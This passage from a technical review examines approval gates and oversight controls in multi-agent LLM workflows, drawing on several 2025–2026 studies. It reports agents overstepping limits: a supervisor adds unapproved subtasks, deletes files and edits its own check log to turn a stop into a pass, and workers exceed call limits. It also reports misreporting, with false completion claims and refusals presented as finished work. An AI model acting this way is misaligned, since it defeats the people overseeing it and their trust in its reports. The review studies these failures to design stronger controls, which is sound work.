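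By default, an ordinary gate in AgentEnsemble stops the run if nobody answers within five minutes. For browser reviews, however, the manual says the default is to continue as if the reviewer had approved. If a developer moved reviews from the terminal to the browser without changing this setting, dependent tasks would start even when the reviewer was away.

In Claude Code, the gate is a program that users can set to run when a subtask is reported complete. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, if the program ends with exit code 2 (an exit code is a number that a program returns when it stops), the subtask stays open and the model receives the program's error message as feedback. In Anthropic's example, the program runs the project's tests and blocks completion if they fail.

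If the check itself crashes, times out or ends with exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, Claude Code accepts the completion and the dependent tasks can start. For some other events, such as tool calls, users can choose to block the action when a check breaks, but that setting doesn't apply to task completion. Anthropic explains that a refusal sends Claude back to work, and Claude can't fix a check that won't run.

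Claude Code ignores exit code 2 if the program prints nothing to its standard output and its error message says that a file is missing. This exception makes sense when the missing file is part of the check. But if the check looks for the file of extracted figures and the worker never wrote one, Claude Code could ignore the refusal, and the ratio agent would start with no figures.

The program receives the subtask's title and description but nothing that identifies a version of the output, so a team that wants later edits to cancel an approval has to build that feature itself. Dependent tasks can also stay blocked unnecessarily because, according to Anthropic, workers sometimes forget to mark finished subtasks as completed.

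### Finding missing gates before a run

A developer can check a workflow for some missing gates without running any agents. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that converts workflows from four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) into graphs and searches them for faults.

The program's basic test for human approval checks only whether the workflow contains a human step. The five-subtask report would pass if a person reviewed only the charts, even though the figures could still reach the draft through the ratios without human review. An optional, stricter test checks whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human step. The program removes all the human steps from the graph, and if the tool is still reachable, at least one path bypasses them.

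Xavier and colleagues ran the basic test on 18 workflows they had written themselves, and 10 had no human step. They chose the workflows partly to include known faults, so the result doesn't estimate how common missing gates are. Some of the 10 involved low-risk work that arguably needed no approval. The other eight had a human step somewhere, but that alone doesn't rule out an unguarded path.

The search takes about a tenth of a second for a graph of 5,000 steps, but it depends on recognising the human steps. In LangGraph, the program looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so it would miss an approval step called "manager sign-off" and could count a model step called "humanise text" as a human step. The stricter test checks only that every path passes through a human step, so a workflow passes even if the same next step follows whether the person approves or rejects.

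## Do agents respect the gate?

Even a workflow with a gate on every path can let unapproved work through if the gates are only instructions. A supervisor told not to start the ratio agent until a reviewer has accepted the figures may start it anyway. If ordinary code launches the agents, as in the scheduling loop described earlier, the gate doesn't depend on the model following that instruction.

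*Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a framework for building software with agents, distinguishes three strengths of enforcement. The weakest is persuasion through instructions, which the agent may ignore. A detailed specification and plan are somewhat stronger, but the agent can go beyond them once it starts building. The strongest are controls that the agent cannot edit. The paper argues for these controls but treats the claim that they improve the output as a hypothesis still to be tested.

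Instructing an agent to wait for approval probably becomes less reliable as workflows grow. According to *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a capable model usually follows a three-step recipe, but in longer workflows it follows some rules and misses others, and each new rule leaves less attention for the rest. The paper's remedy is to put the order of the steps in code and leave the model only the decisions that need reasoning, such as judging whether a check passed.

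### The same limits in a prompt and in code

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared enforcing rules in software with stating them in the prompt. One agent translated a particle physics program from Fortran to C++, and another reviewed the code. In eight runs, with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a program called CodeScribe capped the number of model calls in each pass, rejected forbidden commands and blocked edits to protected files. In three more runs, with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, Claude Code ran nearly the same writing and review loop with the rules stated only in the prompt.

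Under Claude Code, the writing agent frequently exceeded the limit on model calls, once making 67 when the limit was 30. No CodeScribe run exceeded the limit, because CodeScribe counts the calls and stops at 30. The Claude Code runs are therefore better evidence of whether agents respect a limit, but there were only three of them, and the two programs also differed in other ways.

The project also had an approval gate. People recorded approvals in a file that the agents could read but were not supposed to change. Before starting a new group of source files, an agent had to run a script that refused permission if three finished groups were awaiting approval, or if a waiting group contained a failed file. The script could not stop an agent that didn't run it. In the Claude Code version, the prompt was the only thing requiring agents to run the script and the only protection for the approvals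 file.

### A workflow built almost entirely on instructions

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined what agents did when almost every control was an instruction. They studied nine features, or pieces of work, from seven of their own projects between September and October 2026. The outputs included a numerical solver, Python programs, book revisions and the paper itself. Where transcripts survive, Claude Opus 5 produced nearly all the responses.

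The work began with four documents: a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan and a list of subtasks. The user had to approve each one before the next stage could start. A reviewer agent checked each document against a fixed list of defects for that stage. The supervisor then gave each subtask to a new worker, along with a list of the files it could change.

After each block of subtasks, the supervisor compared the project folder with an inventory taken at the start of the round. It was supposed to stop if it found a change that no subtask had declared. Claude Code itself enforced only one control, the reviewer's read-only access.

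The supervisor flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 block checks, and the check stopped the work in four of them:

| Source of the change | Cases | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync software | 6 | The check stopped the work three times. Twice the work stopped because a different test had failed. Once the supervisor deleted the files without asking, and the work then paused. |
| The supervisor, following requests or authorisation from the users | 3 | The work continued each time. |
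| A verification command | 1 | The work continued. |
| A worker | 1 | The check stopped the work. |

The supervisor stopped in four of 11 cases. That low count overstates the problem, because work also halted in three other cases and most of the changes came from sync software. It is more worrying that the supervisor decided for itself when the rule applied and mostly chose to continue.

During one book revision, the supervisor asked the users whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The users replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The supervisor took this as consent and added four subtasks to the approved list.

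The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new subtasks and that one of them left a decision to the worker. It rated the problem "serious", one level below "blocking". The supervisor edited the subtasks and sent them out within two minutes, without requesting another review or asking the users.

The users later ordered it to restore the original figures, and the next block check flagged this as an undeclared change. The supervisor logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued.

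The figure of 11 is also an undercount. Abdo and Brom found other undeclared changes in checks that the supervisor had marked as clean. At least three times, the supervisor took a new inventory that included changes made outside any subtask. Abdo and Brom did not count all these cases, because some involved changes that the users had authorised, which may not count as undeclared.

In the four projects with surviving review reports, the reviewer reported a blocking defect in 15 of 20 artifacts on first review, including every specification and every list of subtasks. It often objected to technical claims without proof, subjective acceptance criteria and tests that nobody could run as written. It was told that "no defect found" should be the usual answer, but it gave that answer in only five of its 111 reports. Abdo and Brom had no independent list of real defects, so they can't say how many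 of these objections were right or how many defects the reviewer missed.

The supervisor also ordered reviews more often than its instructions required. In three projects, it ordered 51 repeat reviews, which used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens in those projects. Thirty of the repeat reviews followed a report with no blocking defect, and six of those 30 found one in the revised document.

The study has no control group, so it can't show what the gates prevented. Workers left only one undeclared change in the project folder, but they might have kept to their files without any checks. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed logs that Claude Code had written. The saved file inventories cover only whole rounds, so nobody can repeat the individual block checks. The study is strongest as a record of specific failures, and its rates may not apply to other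 teams.

### Relying on the worker to say it has finished

A reviewer normally starts work when the worker submits a result, so the gate also depends on the worker reporting its progress correctly. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that in 13 of them, a signal from the model determines whether work continues or stops.

Researchers replayed 336 recorded sessions under two stopping rules. Under the first, the model had to include a marker in its replies giving the current stage of the task, and the session ended if the marker was "completed" or missing. Under the second, the runtime (the software that runs the agent) ignored the marker and checked the state of the environment. For example, if the task was to move a meeting and notify the participants, the runtime would check whether both had happened.

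Under the marker rule, 114 sessions ended correctly (34%), compared with 164 (49%) under the runtime rule. The marker rule ended 62 sessions with the task unfinished because the model wrote a reply without the marker, and another eight because the model reported completion too soon. Neither failure can happen under the runtime rule, which doesn't read the marker. Under the runtime rule, 50 of those 70 sessions finished correctly, and the other 20 failed for reasons that the stopping rule could not fix.

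When an agent in a gated workflow reports completion too early, the reviewer receives unfinished work and may notice the problem. If the agent hits a dead end instead, the reviewer receives nothing and dependent tasks stay blocked.

A separate live test used eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks under the marker rule and 81.1% under the runtime rule. To reach 81.1%, the runtime sent a follow-up message telling agents to use default values for missing details, as the simulated user did under the marker rule. Without that instruction, agents under the runtime rule also completed only 40.8%, because many stopped to ask for details that nobody was going to supply. Moving the stopping decision into code therefore improved completion only when agents were also told how to handle missing details.

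Newer models make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues also asked models to report their stage while they helped simulated telecom customers. Four generations of OpenAI models reported the correct stage this often:

| Model | Before acting | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
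| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

When GPT-6 Astra reported the wrong stage after completion, it always reported an earlier one, so a workflow that relied on its reports would often wait for work that was already done. The last two rows also depend on lenient parsing, because Astra wrapped every reply in an extra layer of formatting and a strict parser rejected all its markers.

Dividing work between agents may encourage false reports of completion. In scripted tests of nine models, none newer than GPT-5.5, Wang and colleagues removed the tool needed for the last step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have meant, reasonably, that their own part was done, but a scheduler could treat the report as completion of the whole task.

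Like other program checks, this one works only when code can detect whether a result is finished. For a written analysis, the reviewer has to check that the result is complete as well as correct.

### Showing, telling and enforcing

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares gates that direct an agent with gates that enforce. A single agent worked through a simulated procurement project, with steps such as requesting quotes and choosing a vendor. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step once, refuse blocked or cancelled steps, and repeat work only when explicitly told to.

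The agent worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three kinds of help. The first was an accurate checklist. The second was a directive for the current request, such as "blocked" or "already done". The third combined the directive with code that refused to record forbidden steps. The table gives the share of 128 projects, each with 15 steps, that the agent finished without a single error:

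| Method | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 50% | 63% | 32% |
| Checklist | 59% | 88% | 36% |
| Directive | 87% | 95% | 75% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 93% | 97% |

When the models ran without reasoning, the checklist helped surprisingly little. In one run, Qwen3-235B wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. Directives worked much better, but the models didn't always follow them. Qwen3-235B carried out a step after being told it was blocked in 19 of 259 cases (7%), and Qwen3.6-35B did so in 15 of 269 (6%). DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all 74 such directives.

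Even a low rate of disobedience per directive can affect many projects, because each project contained five or six directives not to act. Qwen3.6-35B obeyed all of them in only 71% of projects.

Enforcement added little when the model already obeyed. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B did about as well with directives as with enforcement. With reasoning off, it did better with enforcement, but partly because the scoring counted a step as done if the agent quoted the step's code and order number while refusing to do it. More lenient scoring raised its result with directives to 92%, no longer significantly different from the 98% with enforcement. For Qwen3.6-35B, the gap remained large, at 77% with directives and 97% with enforcement.

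Results were similar on an outside benchmark of airline customer service. A gate built from the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Qwen3.6-35B's success rate rose from 73.0% to 75.5%, which could easily be chance. Qwen3.6-35B had attempted something the gate could catch in only 3.5% of conversations, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B.

An enforced gate can also do harm if its information is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the record of which steps were done or blocked, success with Qwen3-235B fell from 98% to 72% with an average of less than one error per project, and to 41% with about two. Rewording the users' requests also reduced success under enforcement, from 100% to 78%, because the model that matched requests to steps sometimes picked the wrong step. Agents working from the conversation or the checklist did about as well as before.

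The worst result came from a test in which the agent had to notice when each of its planned tasks was due. The gate used a second call to the same model to judge whether a task was due. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate rejected about 22 selections per run, 17 of which were correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.55 with the gate, compared with 0.63 with no help and 0.72 with a checklist.

Some agents also reached blocked steps without breaking the rules. When Qwen3.6-35B worked with real tools and the user requested a blocked step, it sometimes completed the missing prerequisites itself and then carried out the step. The gate allowed this because each action was permitted when it happened. Enforcement and directives both reached 88% here, and a stricter gate that also refused anything the user hadn't asked for reached 96%. In a workflow with reviewers, code could prevent this by requiring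 a reviewer to accept each prerequisite before the next step starts.

Finally, an agent may fail to report that the gate refused its work. In the procurement test, Qwen3.6-35B's replies made 70 of 86 refused actions look like completed work. When the gate told the agent about each refusal in the same turn, none of the 89 refusals led to a misleading reply.

These experiments tested whether agents follow the state of a task. No reviewer judged quality, and a step counted as done once it had a valid receipt, even if the work was poor. The results are therefore evidence about whether agents obey, and they support enforcement mainly where forbidden actions are common and code can identify them reliably.

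### Keeping the worker and the approver separate

Enforcing the gate is of little use if the worker can supply the approval itself. One fintech startup required review by someone other than the author, but Manji (2026, cited by Abdo and Brom) found that 71 of the 263 merges made under this rule relied solely on an approval submitted by an agent.

A separate reviewer agent isn't enough either. Abdo and Brom's workflow had one, but the supervisor could send out work despite the reviewer's objections and could edit the log of its own checks. This is another reason to let only the scheduler mark results as accepted. If the approver is a person, no agent should be able to access the person's account or write to the approvals file.

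The supervisor can also influence a reviewer through the prompt. Of the 81 review prompts in Abdo and Brom's transcripts, 39 contained extra text from the supervisor, including summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them. Abdo and Brom suggest that software should write the prompt and include only the document's location and stage, though they haven't tested this.

Evidence that a fresh context helps reviewers find errors is mixed. Song (2026), another study that Abdo and Brom cite, found that a reviewer in a new session caught more planted errors than a second review in the original session, but did not do significantly better than a single review in the original session. The stronger reason to use a separate reviewer is to prevent the agent doing the work from deciding whether it may continue.

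The same separation has to cover changes to the plan, because a supervisor that can add subtasks after approval can approve its own new work without changing any existing verdict. Abdo and Brom propose that software require approval for every subtask added during execution, which would have blocked the four figure replacements until the users agreed to them.

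## Do gates make the final result more accurate?

A gate can improve the final result only if the reviewer notices errors and the corrections reach the workers downstream. Most experiments that compare workflows with and without review found some gain. The measured gain depends on what the reviewer could see and what the gated workflow is compared with. A gated workflow can be much more accurate than an ungated one and still be no better than a single strong agent.

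### Planted errors in the financial report

Singh and Pawar reran their financial workflow with 346 planted errors, this time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared three arrangements. The first had no checks. The second had an end check, in which a program compared the numbers in the edited report with reference values. In the third, the same program ran after each of the first three agents and attached a correction to any number it found wrong.

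| | No checks | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to timing, since the program was the same in both places. But the end check could only detect errors, not change the report, so its 58.4% is in effect a second measurement of the workflow without checks. A fairer end check would have sent the report back with corrections. That might have removed many errors, because a similar program could still find about two thirds of them in the edited reports of the earlier experiment. It would probably have worked less well on ratios and explanations based on a wrong figure, so timing may well matter, but this comparison doesn't measure how much.

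The quality scores need the same caution. Reports with the end check scored 0.28 higher than reports without checks, presumably by chance, since the end check could not alter them. Reports with handoff checks scored 0.23 lower than those without, a smaller difference that could also be chance. Some of that loss may be real, though, because for 87 of the 266 errors that the program caught, the wrong value disappeared but the agents failed to carry the right one forward, which left a gap in the report. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a consistent report built around a wrong figure could score well.

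The program already held the reference values, which few reviewers have, since a team with the correct figures would not need an agent to extract them. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4o without access to the filing flagged 72.0% of the planted errors, close to the 75.4% that the program caught at the first handoff here, but it may also have flagged many correct figures.

Nearly all the detection happened at the first handoff. The program flagged 75.4% of the errors there, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third, but only 76.9% at one or more of them. In whole numbers, the first check caught 261 errors and missed 85, and the two later checks together caught just five of those 85. Singh and Pawar nevertheless multiply the three escape rates, as if each check had a fresh chance of catching every error:

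0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

By this calculation, 10.6% of the errors should have passed all three checks, but 23.1% did. Singh and Pawar compare their prediction with the 16.2% of errors left in the final report. That share is lower because later agents dropped some errors that no check had caught, so the comparison makes the formula look more accurate than it is. The same program with the same reference values tends to miss the same errors again, for instance when it can't match "71200" with "$71.2B". A later gate would probably catch more of the remaining errors if its reviewer worked differently from the earlier ones.

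A strict gate may also do more than this experiment showed. Although the program flagged three quarters of the errors at the first handoff, 70.2% of the altered values still appeared in the ratio agent's output, compared with 92.2% without checks. A strict gate would have withheld the wrong figure instead of passing it on with a correction.

### Checks written by the planner

In VeriMAP, a system from Xu and colleagues, a planning model writes each subtask's checks in advance, and the reviewers have no answer key. GPT-4.1 plans, while GPT-4o-mini carries out the subtasks and judges any checks written in plain language. After repeated failures, the planner writes a new plan.

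Xu and colleagues compared this system with two simpler versions. One passes every result on without review. The other has a generic verifier, an agent with tools that judges each result against the subtask's instructions. They also tested single agents with the same tools. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | No review | Generic verifier | Planner's checks | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4.1 alone |
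|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 61.2% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 81.1% | 90.2% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 27.0% | 36.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 25.0% | 40.8% |

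Accuracy was 11 to 36 points higher with the planner's checks than with no review on every benchmark. Much of this gain came from recovering accuracy lost by dividing the work. GPT-4o-mini solved 90.0% of the school problems working alone, but only 57.2% when it received them in pieces and nobody reviewed the results. GPT-4.1 working alone scored higher than the unreviewed workflow on all five benchmarks and higher than the generic verifier on four.

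The workflow with the planner's checks also scored higher than GPT-4.1 alone on all five benchmarks, but mostly by small margins. The difference was two problems in 500 on Olympiads and three in 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard. The lead was close to ten points only on the news questions. A developer who could give the whole job to the stronger model would therefore gain much less from this gated workflow than the comparison with no review suggests.

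One of the competition problems shows how a specific check can catch an error that a general one misses. It asks for a value of *x* that is never a solution of this equation, whatever the value of *a*:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, so the worker proposed both values. But at *x* = −2 the numerator is also zero and the original equation holds for every *a*, so only *x* = 2 is correct. The generic verifier was given the previous step but not the original equation, and it approved both values. VeriMAP's planner had passed the equation from the first step to the third and written a program to test each value in it. The program rejected −2, and the worker corrected the answer on its next attempt.

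In this example, both the check and the plan were better, and the plan gave the worker and the reviewer the information they needed. The comparison can't separate the effect of the check from that of the plan. A planner that has to write checks may divide the work differently, and a rejection also gives the worker another attempt, which never happens in the workflow without review.

The result depends on the planner too. Xu and colleagues repeated the tests with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and with Claude Sonnet 4 as planners. The planner's checks still beat the generic verifier on the programming and mathematics benchmarks. On the news questions they did worse:

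| Planner | No review | Generic verifier | Planner's checks | Planner model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.0% | 65.8% | 55.8% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2% | 79.0% | 64.6% | 84.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the planner's checks led to worse results than no review, and scores were 20 points lower than when the model answered the questions alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model can already answer well, writing a good plan may be harder than solving the problem. That could explain why Claude did better alone, but the generic verifier also depended on Claude's plans. The checks themselves may also have been wrong. The planner writes them before any worker has read the articles, so it has to guess what a correct answer will look like, and a bad guess can cause a correct result to be rejected. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

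### Gates on single actions

Two studies placed gates before individual database changes in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow a written policy. The airline's tools don't enforce the policy, so if the agent cancels a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the cancellation goes through without an error message. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that in tests with GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state with no error from any tool.

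In one experiment, four small programs read the database before each change and could block it. They checked for forbidden cancellations, incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and edits to records that the agent had not read. On 50 airline tasks, tried five times each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The share of tasks that the agent solved on all five tries rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. A repeat with 15 new tries per task gave nearly the same improvement in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

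Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Such gates can help even when the agent knows the rule. In one task, for example, the customer lies about the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate read the true facts from the database instead of relying on the customer's story. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 tries, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16.

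Some of the four gates were much more useful than others. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were right, but only two of 42 by the baggage gate were. They then tested a set of five gates, removing one at a time. The success rate fell by two points when they removed the cancellation gate and rose by three to six points when they removed any one of the others. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that adding gates improves accuracy.

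Correctly refusing an action doesn't guarantee a correct result either. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found an allowed solution and failed all five tries.

The same four gates raised the newer GPT-5.2's success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 20.8 points. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test. Gates brought no improvement in the shop, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 tries without gates and 37 with them. A programming error in one gate blocked corrected attempts, which accounts for much of that small drop.

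Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so new tasks would be a stricter test. They also did not try stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt. Each refusal came with a reason, so some of the improvement may have come from the explanation rather than the block.

A model did the reviewing in the other study, and the gates made no clear difference. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 90 airline and shop tasks with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, adding three safeguards one after another:

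- With verification alone, GPT-4.1 mini checked each proposed change. If it objected, the software recorded the objection and made the change anyway.
- With correction added, the agent got up to two chances to revise a rejected change. If the last version also failed, the change still went ahead.
- With safe termination added, the software blocked a change that kept failing and ended the conversation.

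Only the last version could enforce a rejection. Without any safeguards, agents made a change in 60 of 540 conversations where the task called for none. With all three, they did so in 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the shop, the full set seemed to do harm with GPT-4.1. Seventeen conversations switched from the right decision on whether to change the database to the wrong one, and only four switched from wrong to right. This effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

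Judging by the logs, the reviewer probably made mistakes because it could not see the full record. The software gave it only the last 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, and reduced these to eight messages if the total was too long. Nearly 60% of the shop's tool results were longer than 800 characters. In one conversation, a customer wanted to change an order that was still pending, which the policy allowed. The word "pending" came at character 950 of the database's reply, so the reviewer never saw it and rejected the change five times. In another, the reviewer could not see that the customer had proved their identity early on. Im did not rerun the test with the full record, so it is unclear how well the same gates would have worked with it.

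Both studies used the same airline tasks, and a likely reason their results differ is that the reviewers had different information. Reddy and colleagues gave their programs the database, while Im gave a model part of a transcript. The models and rules also differed, so this explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested in a controlled comparison.

Neither study tests whether reviewing a finished subtask improves accuracy. Like permission prompts, the gates in these studies control whether a single action may go ahead, and they don't check whether a finished result is good enough for others to build on. A permitted change can still be wrong, and an action gate can't catch a necessary change that the agent forgets to make.

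Im had two people label 120 conversations, and they judged that the agent had mishandled the decision about changing the database in 53 of them. In only 11 of these did the agent make a change it should not have made. In 13, it failed to make a necessary change, and in 25 it made a required change but got the content or timing wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases where automatic evaluators disagreed, so the proportions may not be typical. Still, they show that a reviewer of finished work has to check much more than whether a change was allowed.

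### Does a second agent help?

Adding an agent that comments on the work can make results worse, and it is not the same as adding a gate. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, programming and question answering. Every system ran on GPT-4.1 and had the same tools within each benchmark.

The design most similar to a worker with a reviewer came from AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents. A worker answers, a critic comments, and they alternate for up to five rounds. In a single run of the suite, the pair averaged 62.8%, compared with 74.1% for the agent working alone. On one mathematics benchmark, the score fell from 66.8% to 40.5%. The pair scored slightly higher on two other benchmarks, but those differences were small enough to be chance.

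This critic had no tools and did not receive the full record of the worker's tool use. It also could not accept or reject answers, because the workflow returned the worker's last answer. The result is a reason for caution about adding a critic without evidence or authority, but we can infer little from it about a reviewer who has both.

Over three runs, only one of the six multi-agent designs beat the single agent overall, by about three points. That design generated several versions of an agent's instructions and combined the resulting answers, without a separate reviewer.

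Fu and colleagues also traced how answers to 371 school mathematics problems changed in ChatEval, where three agents discuss a problem before another step extracts the final answer. Six answers changed from wrong to right, while 36 changed from right to wrong. Bad advice did not cause every error. In one problem, someone has 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges and eats 2 pieces of fruit. The first answer and the last agent to speak both gave the correct total of 12, but the workflow returned 10. A gate before the extraction step would not have prevented that error, because it arose afterwards.

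The strongest result in the study came from a workflow with an approval step. Claude Code, running on GPT-4.1, used a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer to answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need tools. The writer was supposed to record only answers that the verifier had approved. This workflow scored 66.7%, compared with 37.6% for the single agent and 46.7% for the best other design.

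We can't credit the verifier for that lead, because Claude Code also had different tools and a different way of managing files and context. Fu and colleagues list a run without the verifier as future work. In the four team runs with detailed logs, the verifier reported on five tasks and never sent any of them back to the solver.

One of these tasks asked how many non-native crocodiles people had found in Florida between 2000 and 2020. The solver answered 11 and named a government database. According to the log, the verifier confirmed that 11 was a valid whole number and that the reasoning was consistent. The answer was right, but the same check could have approved a wrong number.

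### A million steps accepted by vote

A workflow can also accept results without asking anyone to judge them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each step to several copies of a model and moved on only when enough of them agreed. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the 20 disks in this experiment needed at least 1,048,575.

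For each move, GPT-4.1 mini received the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move. It had to give the next move and the resulting position. The software kept asking for answers until one had *k* more votes than any other, with *k* = 3. The next step started from the winning position. The software discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The run finished without any errors.

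Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, the answers are independent, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for the vote. The correct answer then wins with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

The chance of completing a whole task without error is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. If a model makes one mistake per thousand steps, roughly the rate here for answers of normal length, its chance of completing a million steps without voting is practically zero. With *k* = 2 the chance is about 35%, and with *k* = 3 it is 99.9%.

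Voting would also help shorter workflows if the same assumptions held. In the earlier example of five subtasks that each succeed 80% of the time, *k* = 3 would raise the success rate of each subtask to 98.5% and that of the whole chain from 33% to 93%. Each subtask would need about five attempts.

Most jobs fit these assumptions less well than the puzzle does. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and the model only carried it out. Every step had one short correct answer, and the software could count votes by exact match. Three copies of the extraction agent might all report "$63.1 billion", but three drafts of a narrative will almost never match word for word. They suggest that a model could decide which answers mean the same thing, but this would reintroduce a reviewer that can make mistakes.

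Independence is the harder condition to meet. In a preliminary test, the model answered the same 10,000 steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, some steps were much harder for it than others, for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

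If all copies of a model share a misunderstanding, voting makes the result worse. Suppose a filing lists costs for two years side by side and the extraction agent picks the right column only 40% of the time. With *k* = 3, the correct figure would win the vote only about 35% of the time.

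## How often do reviewers approve wrong work?

The value of a gate depends mostly on how many wrong results the reviewer catches. Suppose workers get 20% of subtasks wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors but also rejects 5% of correct results. Out of 100 submissions, it approves 76 of the 80 correct ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so 5% of approved results are wrong. A chain of five subtasks is then fully correct 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, compared with 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% without a gate.

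In general, if workers err at rate *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and rejects a share *f* of the correct results, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

With *e* = 20% and *f* = 5%, this gives:

| Errors caught | Accepted results that are wrong | Five-subtask chains fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% | 94% |
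| 80% | 5% | 77% |
| 50% | 12% | 54% |
| 10% | 19% | 35% |
| 5% | 20% | 33% |

A reviewer that catches 10% of errors is hardly better than no gate. The reviewer in the last row rejects wrong results no more often than correct ones, so its verdicts carry no information. False rejections also reduce accuracy a little, because the worker may get the subtask wrong on the retry. If the reviewer in the 80% row rejected 35% of correct results, 7% of accepted results would be wrong and 69% of chains would be fully correct.

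The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the worker redoes a rejected subtask until the reviewer accepts it, with the same chance of success each time. The constant chance of success is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose instead that the worker always fails on the same 20% of subtasks, and the reviewer has a fresh 80% chance of noticing each time. On those subtasks, a wrong result gets through within three attempts 49% of the time. With no limit on attempts, one always gets through eventually, so the review only delays it.

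### Verifiers that approved almost everything

Xu and colleagues' experiments, where a planning model wrote the checks in one version and a generic verifier judged results in the other, provide some measured rates. The table gives false acceptances and false rejections, apparently as shares of all tasks at the end of the run:

| Benchmark | Generic verifier: false acceptances | Generic verifier: false rejections | Planner's checks: false acceptances | Planner's checks: false rejections |
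|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 18.80% | 14.20% | 21.24% | 4.81% |
| HumanEval | 13.51% | 0.68% | 2.14% | 18.57% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 71.62% | 0.00% | 22.97% | 21.62% |
| GSM8K | 12.80% | 1.80% | 6.40% | 0.40% |
| Olympiads | 65.40% | 1.40% | 55.40% | 1.00% |

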